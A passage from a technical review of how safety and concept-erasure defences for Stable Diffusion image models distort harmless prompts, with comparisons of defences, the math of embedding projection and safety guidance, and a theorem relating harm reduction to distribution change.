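| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |

The last column covers every other object, not just close neighbours. SPM did worst in both columns, so a method can do more damage to other concepts without erasing its target any better. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were similar.

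Erasure can also attach an adjective to the wrong object. The researchers erased one of two objects and then asked for both, such as a wooden bench and a bird. The second object wrongly took on the first one's attribute in 35.0% of cases with the base model and in 52.1% to 61.1% after erasure. One picture showed a wooden bird. These prompts name the erased concept, so they aren't benign by that defence's standard, but the bird was a harmless part of the request.

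In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) instead chose neighbours by their relationship to the erased concept. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with more than ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. They used CLIP to check whether each image showed the requested concept, and the table gives the percentage that did.

| Relationship | Example of erased concept and neighbour | Base | UCE | MACE | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
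|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | Cat, tiger | 85.0 | 82.7 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Often named together | Sun, moon | 88.5 | 86.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 64.6 | 57.5 |
| Similar artistic style | Degas, Cassatt | 69.0 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 40.3 | 27.4 | 22.8 |

Prompts for an artist's style changed the most by far. For example, a model with Degas erased can produce quite a different style when asked for a picture in the style of Mary Cassatt. UCE again did the least damage, and its losses in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

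CLIP is a fairly crude measure, but Amara and colleagues found the same pattern with Gecko, a structured score that works much like TIFA. After they erased "cat", "goat", "goldfish" or Van Gogh, scores on prompts for related concepts fell by 3.4 points with UCE, 9.0 with AdvUnlearn and 9.8 with MACE. In a small study with 11 colleagues, participants also preferred the base model's pictures of related concepts to UCE's, clearly for quality but less strongly for how well the picture matched the text.

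In both studies, neighbouring concepts were harmed and UCE harmed other concepts least, but the amount of harm differed. UCE lowered scores by 2.3 points on lookalikes in Amara and colleagues' test, and by 25 points across all other objects in Saha and colleagues' test. The tests used different prompts and checks, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "English Springer", a breed of dog, sharply reduced the model's ability to draw closely related concepts but left most others unchanged. The exceptions were "Oboe" and "Bell Cote" (a small shelter for church bells), which the model had drawn correctly only about 60% of the time before the erasure, compared with nearly 100% for the others. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the exceptions were "Bell Cote" and "Projector". Prompts for things that the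 base model draws less reliably may therefore be at risk whatever the defence targets, though a handful of concepts is weak evidence for a general rule.

Cups and spaniels are stand-ins for harmful content, and results for them may not carry over to the real thing. RECE lost 34.6 points on other objects in Saha and colleagues' test, but only 1.5 points on TIFA in Yousaf and colleagues' comparison, where it was used to stop sexual images. Amara and colleagues tested some explicit concepts, but for those they report a single score that combines successful erasure with preservation of neighbours, so we can't tell how much the neighbours lost.

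### Food, and other prompts with no obvious link to the harm

TIFA sorts its questions by what they ask about, which lets Yousaf and colleagues break down the average for each defence. These are the percentages of correct answers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ordered by how much DES lost:

| Questions about | Base | DES | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 84.1 | 71.1 | 54.9 | 68.7 |
| Materials | 83.7 | 74.6 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
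| Colours | 79.9 | 73.7 | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| Objects | 78.9 | 73.2 | 62.9 | 67.1 |
| Activities | 68.2 | 63.5 | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| Locations | 89.8 | 85.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 |
| Shapes | 58.0 | 53.6 | 46.4 | 37.7 |
| Animals | 82.8 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| Counts | 63.6 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
| Other attributes | 79.6 | 77.4 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| Spatial relations | 52.9 | 51.7 | 47.4 | 41.9 |

DES targets sexual content, but it also lost 13 points on food prompts, which have no link to sexual content that a user could guess from the prompt. MACE lost 29.2 points on food, and its target is probably nudity. Yousaf and colleagues don't state which concept the published version of MACE they ran erases, but they scored its safety on sexual images.

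Food was the worst category for five of the eight defences (DES, MACE, RECE, SafeCLIP and SafeRCLIP). Of the other three, AdvUnlearn lost most on shapes and counts, STEREO lost 9.9 points on activities but 4.7 on food, and Safe Latent Diffusion lost only 1.8 on food. Small differences between categories may be noise. RECE's score on shapes apparently rose from 58.0 to 66.7, but a defence against nudity is unlikely to have made the model better at drawing shapes.

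Scores for spatial relations barely changed under DES. This may be partly because the base model answers only 52.9% of these questions correctly, so its score had less room to fall. That can't be the whole reason, because the score fell 11 points under AdvUnlearn. On a second structured test, T2I-CompBench++, DES also left spatial scores almost unchanged, while its colour score fell from 0.37 to 0.31.

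The problem with food appears on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as well as 1.4. On 2.1, SAGE, which Yousaf and colleagues built on top of DES, lost 6.5 points on food, more than in any other category. AlignGuard lost 2.3 points on food on the same model and 5.4 on activities, its largest loss. The damage therefore seems to depend more on how the defence works than on the subject of the prompt, so a developer can't find the vulnerable prompts just by listing topics that sound risky.

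A broader target probably increases drift too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained MACE on images made from 14 keywords that cover nudity, violence and horror. Its CLIPScore on everyday captions was 16.4, compared with 23.8 for the version that Yousaf and colleagues tested. The setups differ in other ways, but the gap is very large for this score. When Yousaf and colleagues extended SAGE from sexual content to violence and illegal activity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its CLIPScore fell from 26.3 to 24.9.

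### Which people and subjects bear the cost?

The evidence here is limited. None of the studies above compares a defended model with its base model on harmless prompts about women, queer people or disabled people.

Bias in a defended model is not necessarily evidence of drift, because the model may have inherited it from its base model. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested ten Stable Diffusion models and found that they disproportionately showed Black people in violent scenes. These models had no working safety measures, so the bias came from the base models. Refusals, such as declining to draw a breastfeeding mother, are also distinct from drift.

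Chen and colleagues tested whether 13 methods remove only sexual body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures or other exposed parts too. They scored each method by taking the percentage by which it reduced detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks, then subtracting the percentage reduction for parts such as feet, armpits and bellies. A higher score means a more selective defence. Safe Latent Diffusion scored 12.0 at its medium setting but 3.8 at its strongest. SalUn, an erasure method trained on unsafe images, scored −6.4, so it removed parts such as feet and bellies at a higher rate than sexual ones. A score near zero is ambiguous, because a method that removes nearly everything also gets one, but a clearly negative score indicates poor selectivity.

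Some safety scores reward defences for removing harmless bare skin. Yousaf and colleagues count nudity on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, with a detector that also registers bellies and armpits. These two made up 279 of the base model's 613 detections. DES cut bellies from 127 to 2 and armpits from 152 to 8, and both reductions improve its safety total. Some of those pictures were probably harmless, since Chen and colleagues' annotators found nudity in only 15.5% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the full I2P set. A defence that put everyone in a long-sleeved shirt would score very well on this count, even though the shirts would be wrong for a prompt about a swimming lesson.

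Defences against nudity probably affect harmless prompts about women and men differently. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced RECE, reports that nearly every method it tested removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. It attributes this to Stable Diffusion's tendency to draw women when the prompt is "nudity". Yousaf and colleagues found a similar pattern for RECE, with detections of female genitals falling from 30 to 1 and male genitals from 10 to 3, though these numbers are small. If a defence associates nudity mainly with women, it could also distort harmless pictures of women more, such as an illustration for a breast cancer leaflet. However, these studies measured the effect on prompts that tend to produce nudity, not on prompts for medical leaflets.

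**Art.** The results for artists are the strongest direct evidence about any subject in this group, but they concern the erasure of a named artist, which developers do mainly for copyright reasons, so they don't show how a nudity defence affects a request for a Renaissance painting. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, their defence adds clothing to a statue. They present this as a success on an unsafe prompt, but it would be drift under a policy that allows classical sculpture.

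**Medicine and history.** Park and colleagues' embeddings suggest that medical and historical prompts are both at risk, but their 27.0% is an average over all five groups of terms, so it doesn't show whether "bleeding" does worse than "referee". Another concern is that the 14 keywords Chen and colleagues chose to erase include "blood", "corpse", "weapons" and "exposed bone", which a surgeon or a historian might need. They tested the resulting models on everyday captions, which would describe very few such scenes.

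**Queer and disabled people.** The same list includes "distorted face". Erasing that could plausibly alter pictures of people with facial differences, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it. Park and colleagues' unsafe terms include "homophobic", "transphobic" and "ableist". The embeddings of these words may well be close to those of words for the people targeted, so removing the hateful meaning could also change the meaning of a prompt about a transgender woman at work or a wheelchair user at a party. None of the 150 safety-adjacent terms names a sexuality, a gender identity or a disability, so the study can't show whether this happens. Adding such terms to the lists would take little work, and generating the matching images with and without a defence would not take much more.

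## Why does removing harmful meaning disturb harmless meaning?

An embedding uses the same numbers to represent harmful and harmless content. The numbers that help to represent a stabbing also help to represent a nurse dressing a wound, so a defence that changes them for one prompt can change them for the other. How this happens depends on whether the defence edits the embedding, steers the denoiser or retrains the text encoder.

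### Removing a direction from the embedding

SAFREE and similar defences treat harmful meaning as a set of directions in the space of embeddings. The designer writes a list of harmful terms and runs them through the text encoder. A standard calculation (singular value decomposition) then finds the k directions that account for most of the resulting embeddings. Together, these directions make up the unsafe subspace. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. In its simplest form, the defence replaces an embedding e with

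e′ = e − UUᵀe

The product Uᵀe measures how far e extends along each unsafe direction, and multiplying by U turns those measurements into the part of e to subtract. This operation, called projection, leaves e′ with no component in the unsafe subspace.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first is its position along a direction the designer derived from violent terms, and the second stands for everything else in the prompt.

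| Prompt | Embedding | After projection | Share of squared length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man stabbed in an alley | (0.96, 0.28) | (0, 0.28) | 92% |
| A nurse dressing a wound | (0.60, 0.80) | (0, 0.80) | 36% |
| Three golden retrievers | (0.10, 0.995) | (0, 0.995) | 1% |

The harmful prompt loses the most, as the designer intended, and the retriever prompt barely changes. But the nurse's prompt loses 0.60 because "wound" lies partly along the violent direction, so the wound may well be missing from the picture.

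Turning the defence down doesn't solve this. If it subtracts only half of the unsafe component, that component falls to 0.48 in the stabbing prompt and 0.30 in the nurse's prompt. The harmful prompt loses 1.6 times as much as the medical one at every strength, so a setting strong enough to remove nearly all of the stabbing removes nearly all of the wound too.

Projection also erases differences between harmless prompts. If two embeddings differ only along the removed direction, they become identical. The embeddings of "a nurse dressing a wound" and "a nurse dressing a doll" could end up very close together.

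*DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses a variant on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one direction for each of seven harmful categories. The directions come from a linear classifier trained to tell the harmful categories apart, without any benign prompts. The "violence" direction is therefore whatever separates violent prompts from sexual or hateful ones, and a prompt about a boxing match could easily lie far along it. The method subtracts the component along each direction separately, so it removes the same meaning twice where two directions overlap. It then shifts every prompt by the average difference between unsafe and safe examples, and limits the total change to 10% of the embedding's size.

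Tan and colleagues also varied that limit. Raising it increased the reduction in unsafe images on one set of attack prompts from 68.4% to 92.9%, but it also caused larger changes to images for harmless COCO captions, with FID against the undefended model's images rising from 15.4 to 27.7. FID doesn't measure how many of those changes were errors, but CLIPScore also fell slightly at the default limit, from 31.32 to 30.66.

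### What safety guidance does to a harmless prompt

Safe Latent Diffusion changes the denoiser's noise estimate and leaves the embedding unchanged. It subtracts a safety term, γ = μ × [ε(z, u) − ε(z, ∅)], from the difference that the prompt c makes to that estimate, where u is the text that lists unwanted content.

The program calculates the factor μ separately for every number in the noise estimate:

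μ = min(1, s_S × |ε(z, c) − ε(z, u)|) where ε(z, c) − ε(z, u) < λ, and μ = 0 elsewhere

Here s_S is the safety scale and λ is the threshold. (Schramowski and colleagues print "max" instead of "min", but their explanation describes a factor that stops at 1.)

This rule does not measure whether the picture is harmful. The correction acts wherever the estimate for the prompt is lower than, or only slightly above, the estimate for the unwanted text. For a prompt unrelated to the list, this probably happens for about half of the numbers, since either of two unrelated numbers is equally likely to be the smaller. The size of the correction depends on how much the unwanted text would change the current picture. Adding "blood" and "suffering" to a half-finished picture of dogs would change it, so γ is not zero.

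At one spot in the retriever picture, suppose the estimate is 0.10 with an empty prompt, 0.14 with the retriever prompt and 0.16 with the unwanted text. With a guidance scale of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. At the medium safety setting, λ is 0.01 and s_S is 1,000. The difference of −0.02 is below the threshold, so μ reaches its limit of 1 and γ is 0.06. The result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.06) = −0.05. The correction outweighs the prompt's own contribution, and this spot moves the opposite way. (The example leaves out momentum, which carries part of earlier corrections forward.)

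If the retriever estimate had been 0.18, the medium setting would have left the spot unchanged. The strong setting has a threshold of 0.025, so it would have cut the guided value from 0.70 to 0.25.

Schramowski and colleagues tested all four settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of images that automatic classifiers judged inappropriate on I2P, the set of prompts that tend to produce such images. It also gives FID on ordinary COCO captions.

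| Setting | Steps before guidance starts | Threshold λ | Inappropriate images, % | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 39 | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29 | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19 | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13 | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1.0 | 9 | 18.76 |

The timing of safety guidance matters because the early steps settle the composition. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) warns that early guidance causes a "severe mode shift", meaning the denoiser moves towards a substantially different picture. The maximum setting starts guidance immediately, and its threshold is so high that nearly every number falls below it.

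The evidence on how much removing harmful meaning harms ordinary prompts is mixed. In a user study by Schramowski and colleagues, about 60% of judgements rated the defended image as matching the caption at least as well as the base model's image. They conclude that users slightly preferred the defended images, but the 60% includes ties, and the other 40% favoured the base model. Yousaf and colleagues measured a 3.1% fall in TIFA at the medium setting, which suggests a small loss.

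Users preferred the quality of the strongly guided images. Schramowski and colleagues think this may be because the images showed more positive content, such as happy pets. If so, guidance away from "suffering" changed pictures that had no suffering in them.

### Why the push can be strongest where it is least needed

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) analyses a simpler method, plain negative guidance, which subtracts the difference between the unwanted estimate and the empty-prompt estimate everywhere. If p is the probability that the current noisy picture belongs to the unwanted kind, this difference follows the slope of log p, which is how quickly log p changes as the picture changes.

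In the simplest case, all pictures fall into two bell-shaped clusters of equal width, one harmful and one harmless. The strength of the push is then proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that a picture is harmful. A picture that is almost certainly harmless (p = 0.01) therefore gets a push 99 times as strong as one that is almost certainly harmful (p = 0.99). To correct this, the paper multiplies the push by p/(1 − p), which makes it proportional to p in this case.

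Real pictures don't form two neatly separated clusters, and the paper warns against reading too much into such simple models. Safe Latent Diffusion also differs from plain negative guidance because its threshold switches off part of the correction. Still, the calculation shows that guidance away from harm doesn't automatically weaken when the picture contains nothing harmful.

A safety score can cause a similar problem. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced STG, the defence that improved FID while slightly lowering text match in Park and colleagues' tests. The paper considers guiding the unfinished picture towards a higher score from a safety model. This method assumes the score is exactly proportional to the probability that the picture is safe. A score that only ranks pictures in the right order can still pull the results away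 from what the text alone would produce.

For example, a safety model might give a score of 0.8 to an image of a swimmer in a swimsuit and 0.9 to an image of the same swimmer in a wetsuit. If the policy allows both, the true probability of being safe is close to 1 for each, and neither image needs changing. But guidance that follows the score will still change the swimsuit to a wetsuit.

### Harmful meanings do not share one small subspace

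Park and colleagues tested whether one reusable subspace could represent harmful meaning. In the main tests, they used their seven lists of 30 unsafe terms, one for each harmful category, and the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose embeddings have 768 numbers.

They first built a subspace for each category and measured how much each pair of subspaces overlapped:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

U and V hold the k directions of the two subspaces, and ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. Identical subspaces score 1, and random ones score k/768 on average, or about 0.01 for the sizes tested. Harmful categories, such as hate and self-harm, averaged 0.028, only slightly more than the 0.021 average for unrelated harmless categories, such as food and animals. Groups of dog breeds averaged 0.076.

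However, Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average embedding before making this comparison. The test therefore shows that terms vary in different ways within each category, but it can't rule out that all seven categories are shifted in the same direction relative to harmless terms.

A subspace also depended on which words were used to build it. Two subspaces built from separate samples of ten terms in the same harmful category had an average overlap of only 0.563. The average was slightly higher for harmless categories, at 0.618, so this seems to be a problem with short word lists in general.

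They then built a subspace from six categories and tested it on the seventh. They measured coverage, the average share of each term's squared length that lies in the subspace:

coverage = average of ‖Uᵀe‖² / ‖e‖²

This is the quantity in the last column of the nurse example. If the subspace worked equally well on a new category, the ratio of the seventh category's coverage to that of the other six would be close to 1. It was far lower, and using more directions did not bring it close to 1. Some of the shortfall is probably an artefact, because the researchers built the subspace from the same terms they used to measure coverage of the six categories. Testing new terms from those six categories would give a fairer comparison.

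The final coverage problem is how many directions harmful meaning takes up. Park and colleagues estimate this with the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the variation that lies along direction j. If the variation is split equally among ten directions, the effective rank is 10, and if it all lies along one direction, the effective rank is 1. A single harmful category had an effective rank of about 22, and all seven categories together had an effective rank of 187.47.

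The length of the lists limits these figures. Thirty terms can vary along at most 29 directions, and 210 terms along at most 209, so longer lists might give higher numbers. The paper reports no effective rank for harmless lists, so 22 may simply be typical of 30 varied phrases. The figure of 187 may not be exact, because seven categories with nothing in common and an effective rank of 22 each would give 154, plus at most 6 for the differences between their averages, for a total of at most 160. Harmful terms still clearly vary along many directions.

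A small subspace misses many harms. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Park and colleagues found that projection with one pooled subspace still let 45.6% of attacks through. They ran three trials of 30 prompts each, drawn from sets on which about 80% to 96% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model. A larger subspace catches more harmful terms but also removes more of everything else. Removing 187 of 768 directions would take away about 24% of the squared length of an embedding that extended equally in every direction. Real embeddings are less even, so 24% is only a rough guide to what an unrelated prompt would lose.

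Park and colleagues call the two requirements coverage and selectivity. Their projection tests showed that the two conflict, since safety-adjacent terms changed more as the subspace grew. But they did not subtract the average embedding before those tests, so the leading direction probably includes something common to all short phrases. Removing it would disturb harmless terms for reasons unrelated to harm. Choosing the directions more carefully might avoid part of the damage.

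### How retraining the text encoder squeezes prompts together

The defences that retrain the text encoder (DES, AdvUnlearn, SafeCLIP and SafeRCLIP) differ mainly in where they move the embeddings of unsafe prompts. SafeCLIP moves them toward safe counterparts from an outside source, while DES moves them toward a distant safe anchor.

Yousaf and colleagues describe the resulting damage to harmless prompts as "semantic collapse", which has two parts. The first is contraction, where the embeddings of benign prompts move closer together. They measure the spread of B benign prompts as

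S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

where zᵢ is the embedding of prompt i, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average of all the embeddings. The spread ratio is S after retraining divided by S before it, so a ratio below 1 means contraction. It was 0.80 for DES and 0.72 for AdvUnlearn (0.71 in another of the paper's tables). Since S uses squared distances, the typical distance between two prompts shrank by about 11% with DES and 15% with AdvUnlearn.

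The second part is neighbourhood distortion. For each prompt, the researchers list the K prompts with the most similar embeddings before and after retraining, then calculate the Jaccard overlap of the two lists:

Jᵢ = (number of prompts on both lists) / (number of prompts on at least one list)

If a prompt keeps four of its five nearest neighbours, the two lists contain six different prompts between them, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. DES averaged 0.52 and AdvUnlearn 0.50, so roughly a third of each prompt's neighbours changed.

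A separate check compared the distances between all pairs of 400 benign prompts before and after DES. The rank correlation was only 0.343, where 1 would mean that the order of the distances had stayed the same.

The TIFA categories that contracted more under DES, or lost more neighbours, also tended to lose more detail in their images. The correlation with the fall in accuracy was −0.86 for the spread ratio and −0.90 for neighbour overlap. Food had both the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest fall in accuracy. This contraction partly explains the surprising result for food, but it leaves open why DES squeezed food prompts together so much.

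### Why staying near the old position is not enough

These defences already try to protect harmless prompts. Most of them add a penalty during training that keeps each benign embedding close to its original position:

penalty = 1 − (1/B) Σ cos(new embedding i, old embedding i)

This formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't measure whether prompts stay distinct from each other. Suppose the embeddings of "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" are 10 degrees apart. If each moves 5 degrees towards the other, they become identical, and the embedding no longer specifies how many dogs to draw. Yet the cosine of 5 degrees is 0.996, so the penalty is only 0.004.

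If both embeddings instead move 5 degrees in the same direction, they stay 10 degrees apart. But the penalty for this harmless shift is the same as for one that erases the number of dogs.

The penalty also covers only the benign prompts used in training. Yousaf and colleagues follow the DES training protocol for their own method and use 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the sexual category of a safety dataset. Such pairs probably contain few detailed descriptions of food, which might be one reason food is poorly protected.

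### How well does semantic collapse explain drift?

The correlations of −0.86 for spread and −0.90 for neighbour overlap are strong, but TIFA has only eleven categories. Even if the categories were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.54 to −0.96 for spread and −0.65 to −0.97 for neighbour overlap. The categories aren't independent, since one prompt can supply questions about food, colour and counting. Food is also an extreme case that could strengthen the correlations a lot by itself.

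Comparisons between methods support the neighbour measure less strongly. DES and AdvUnlearn have almost the same neighbour overlap, but AdvUnlearn lost nearly three times as much on TIFA. The spread ratio does distinguish them, and Yousaf and colleagues report a similar trend for SafeCLIP and SafeRCLIP, but four existing defences are limited evidence for a pattern.

The best evidence for a causal link comes from changing the training. When the researchers added a penalty for contraction to DES, TIFA rose from 71.6 to 74.5. A penalty for changing the relations between neighbouring prompts raised it to 76.0, close to the undefended model's 76.3. The researchers based their own defence, SAGE, on these penalties. The improvement suggests the geometry matters, but each penalty also restrains the retraining in general, so it may help for other reasons too.

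Semantic collapse can't explain all drift. MACE and RECE edit the denoiser and leave the text encoder unchanged, so the text embeddings don't contract, yet food was their worst category too. Either these methods cause a similar distortion inside the denoiser, or food prompts are fragile for some other reason.

There is less evidence about the denoiser. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only text encoders. Tan and colleagues tested the two parts of their defence separately on harmless COCO captions, and both changed the images. Editing the text embedding changed them more, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.40 from the base model's images, compared with 0.26 for editing features inside the denoiser. But these figures depend on the strength of each edit, and LPIPS also counts changes that don't affect meaning.

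Tan and colleagues also found that some weight-editing defences made the images from certain prompts less safe. On sexual prompts from I2P, an erasure method called ESD produced 12% more unsafe images than undefended Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers examined 68 cases behind results like this for ESD and judged 45 of the defended images to be unsafe. They think that suppressing one concept displaces neighbouring concepts, sometimes towards harmful content. This is plausible, but they did not measure any displacement. Any defence that changes images would also turn some safe ones unsafe by chance.

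### If harmful prompts are separable, why can't a defence remove only the harm?

Some papers on defences seem to contradict this account. Tan and colleagues state that unsafe and benign meanings show "strong linear separability" in CLIP's embedding space, which means that a single flat boundary can separate harmful prompts from benign ones. They infer that a defence can suppress unsafe meanings while preserving benign ones. They support the separability claim by citing only the paper that introduced CLIP, which didn't study safety defences.

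*SafeGuider* offers more direct evidence. It finds that the embeddings of the marker that ends each prompt form distinct clusters for benign prompts and two families of attack prompts. The benign set includes prompts with sensitive words, such as one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones". Park and colleagues' classifier also recognised nearly all unsafe terms, though it made mistakes on safety-adjacent ones.

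Both findings can be true, because it is much easier to separate harmful prompts from benign ones than to remove harmful meaning without changing the benign ones. Separation only requires harmful prompts to score higher than benign ones along the harmful direction, but removal also changes benign prompts unless their scores are close to zero. In the two-dimensional example, the stabbing prompt scores 0.96 along the violent direction and the nurse's prompt scores 0.60, so a boundary at 0.80 separates them perfectly. But projection sets both scores to zero, so the nurse's prompt loses its 0.60.

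A boundary can also separate two groups that differ in only one direction. All seven harmful categories may be shifted the same way relative to harmless terms, which would let a classifier detect them, while the details of each category lie along many other directions. Removing the shared direction would then leave much of the harmful meaning behind. The distances reported in *SafeGuider* are consistent with this explanation. On a measure where 0 means no difference, the two families of attacks were 1.000 apart, further than either was from the benign prompts (0.496 and 0.993).

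Attack prompts often contain garbled strings of words, so a classifier may partly be detecting strange writing instead of harmful meaning. With 768 numbers per embedding, a flat boundary can also usually separate a few hundred training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. A classifier's accuracy is therefore good evidence of separability only when it is measured on new prompts, including many safety-adjacent ones.

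Tan and colleagues report that changing every prompt disturbs harmless ones. They accept this because a defence that must first recognise harmful prompts gives no protection against those it misses.

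## Is some drift unavoidable?

Tan and colleagues accept that every effective defence must disturb some harmless prompts. If that were true, developers could only try to keep the damage small. A short theorem from 2026 shows that a generator can't become safer without changing what it draws, but it requires change only on prompts for which the base model produces harmful images, so it doesn't establish their view.

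### The theorem

Since the picture depends on the seed, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, a revised version of their paper with the two prompt guards, compare the whole range of pictures that a prompt can produce with and without a defence. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same outcome:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets of images A

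Here P and Q are the two models' probability distributions over images. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) Suppose the base model draws three dogs for the retriever prompt 60% of the time, and the defended model 45% of the time. The distance is at least 0.15, and it is larger if the probability of some other outcome, such as a blue vase, differs by more. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for models that never produce the same image.

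The theorem also needs a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful each image is. A prompt's expected harm is the average score of the images it can produce. If the score is simply yes or no, expected harm is the probability of a harmful image. For any prompt c,

h(c) ≥ h\*(c) − TV(c)

where h\*(c) is the base model's expected harm, h(c) is the defended model's, and TV(c) is the distance between their image distributions for that prompt.

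With a yes-or-no score, expected harm is the probability that the image is harmful. Total variation limits how much the probability of any event can change, so expected harm can't change by more than TV(c). With a graded score, expected harm is the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that an image scores at least t. Each of those probabilities changes by at most TV(c), so their average does too.

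Averaging over all the prompts that people use gives

H + D ≥ H\*

where H and H\* are the average harm with and without the defence, and D is the average distance from the base model. Lee and colleagues call the theorem "intentionally elementary". It holds for every kind of defence and every harm score between 0 and 1.

### How much change does it require?

Suppose one prompt in ten has an expected harm of 0.4 and the others have none. A defence cuts the 0.4 to 0.1.

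| | Risky prompts (10%) | Other prompts (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from the base model | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Harm with the defence | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Smallest possible distance from the base model | 0.3 | 0 | 0.03 |

A defence can in principle achieve this minimum. If 40% of the images for the risky prompts are harmful, it can replace three quarters of those with harmless images and leave all other images unchanged. That changes 30% of the images for risky prompts. Someone who asks for three retrievers still gets exactly the image that the base model would have generated.

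A cruder defence might achieve the same safety by moving every prompt a distance of 0.3, making the average ten times the minimum. Both defences satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that changing the retrievers is unavoidable.

Lee and colleagues draw the same conclusion. If a policy tolerates an expected harm of up to τ, a defence that meets the policy must satisfy

TV(c) ≥ max(0, h\*(c) − τ)

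Prompts already within the limit therefore "require no distributional movement". Their experiments use a limit of 0.05, so a prompt that gives a harmful image 4% of the time needs no change.

### A change in the distribution is not always drift

A minimum total variation distance is not a minimum amount of drift, because total variation counts every difference between two sets of images, whether or not it affects their meaning. If a defence made every picture very slightly brighter, the distance could be close to 1 even though the pictures still showed the same things. Total variation also ignores which seed gives which picture. A defence that swapped pictures between seeds would have a distance of 0, even though it and the base model would produce different images from the same seed.

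A large distance does not guarantee safety either. Turning every retriever into a poodle would move the distribution a long way without removing any harm.

What would a well-aimed change look like? Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from a desired distribution p and an unwanted distribution r. They look for a new distribution that overlaps p as much as possible and r as little as possible, with a weight γ greater than 1 on avoiding r. Where several distributions do equally well, they choose the one closest to p. The solution keeps an image x only if

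p(x) > γ × r(x)

and scales up the probabilities of the remaining images so that they add up to 1. The images that stay keep their relative frequencies, so if pictures of a standing dog were twice as common as pictures of a sitting one, they still are.

For a safety defence, p could describe the base model's images for a prompt and r harmful images. The rule would then keep most of the harmless images, but not necessarily all. With γ = 2, it would drop an image that is 1.5 times as likely under p as under r, and some such images may be acceptable.

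Real steering methods can change more than this. Wang and colleagues tested several on synthetic data with 40 clusters, where they knew which clusters should survive. Dynamic negative guidance, which rescales the push according to the probability of harm, displaced some of the clusters it should have kept. Safe Denoiser removed the unwanted clusters more effectively than plain negative guidance, but weakened or lost wanted clusters near them. The researchers' own sampler came closest to the correct result, judging by plots of the samples. Clusters of points are much simpler than pictures, but the tests show that a method can damage wanted content even when the ideal result leaves it intact.

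### Harmless prompts that sometimes give harmful images

Some prompts ask for nothing harmful but sometimes produce harmful pictures. The theorem implies that a defence must change the output for these prompts, and most users would want it to.

Schramowski and colleagues, for example, tested prompts that combine a nationality with "body". Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting reduced the share of nude images from over 75% to 12.0% for Japan, and from 35% to 9.25% on average over 50 countries. By the theorem, the distribution of images must have moved by at least about 0.63 for Japan, and by at least about 0.26 on average. Those are large changes for prompts that didn't mention nudity. Judging by web image search, the researchers expected such prompts to give comparisons of average bodies, or even national flags.

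Prompts about women show the same problem. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) tested Stable Diffusion with the prompt "woman from" followed by a country. An automatic detector gave the pictures of Latin American women an average "sexy" score of 0.63, compared with 0.11 for "woman from the UK". The model's built-in safety checker blocked 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, while the study found no blocked images for "person" or "man".

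Toxic wording is a poor guide to which prompts produce inappropriate images. Schramowski and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the 4,703 I2P prompts contained toxic language, yet between 34% and 52% of the resulting images were inappropriate, depending on the category. The other 98.5% of prompts aren't necessarily benign, since a user can request something harmful in polite words.

A change can be necessary without causing drift. A perfect image checker would discard each harmful picture and have the base model try again with a new seed. If the base model produces harmful images with probability h, this moves the distribution by exactly h, the smallest distance that could remove all the harm. Every picture the user receives is one the base model could have drawn for that prompt. Retrying takes time, since the system needs 1/(1 − h) attempts on average, or four when h is 75%.

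Even this procedure could make the results match the prompt less well. If most of the base model's harmless pictures for "Japanese body" were flags, discarding the nude pictures would leave the user with mostly flags. There would then be too few good pictures to choose from, and a better defence would have to generate something new.

### Do safer defences change harmless images more?

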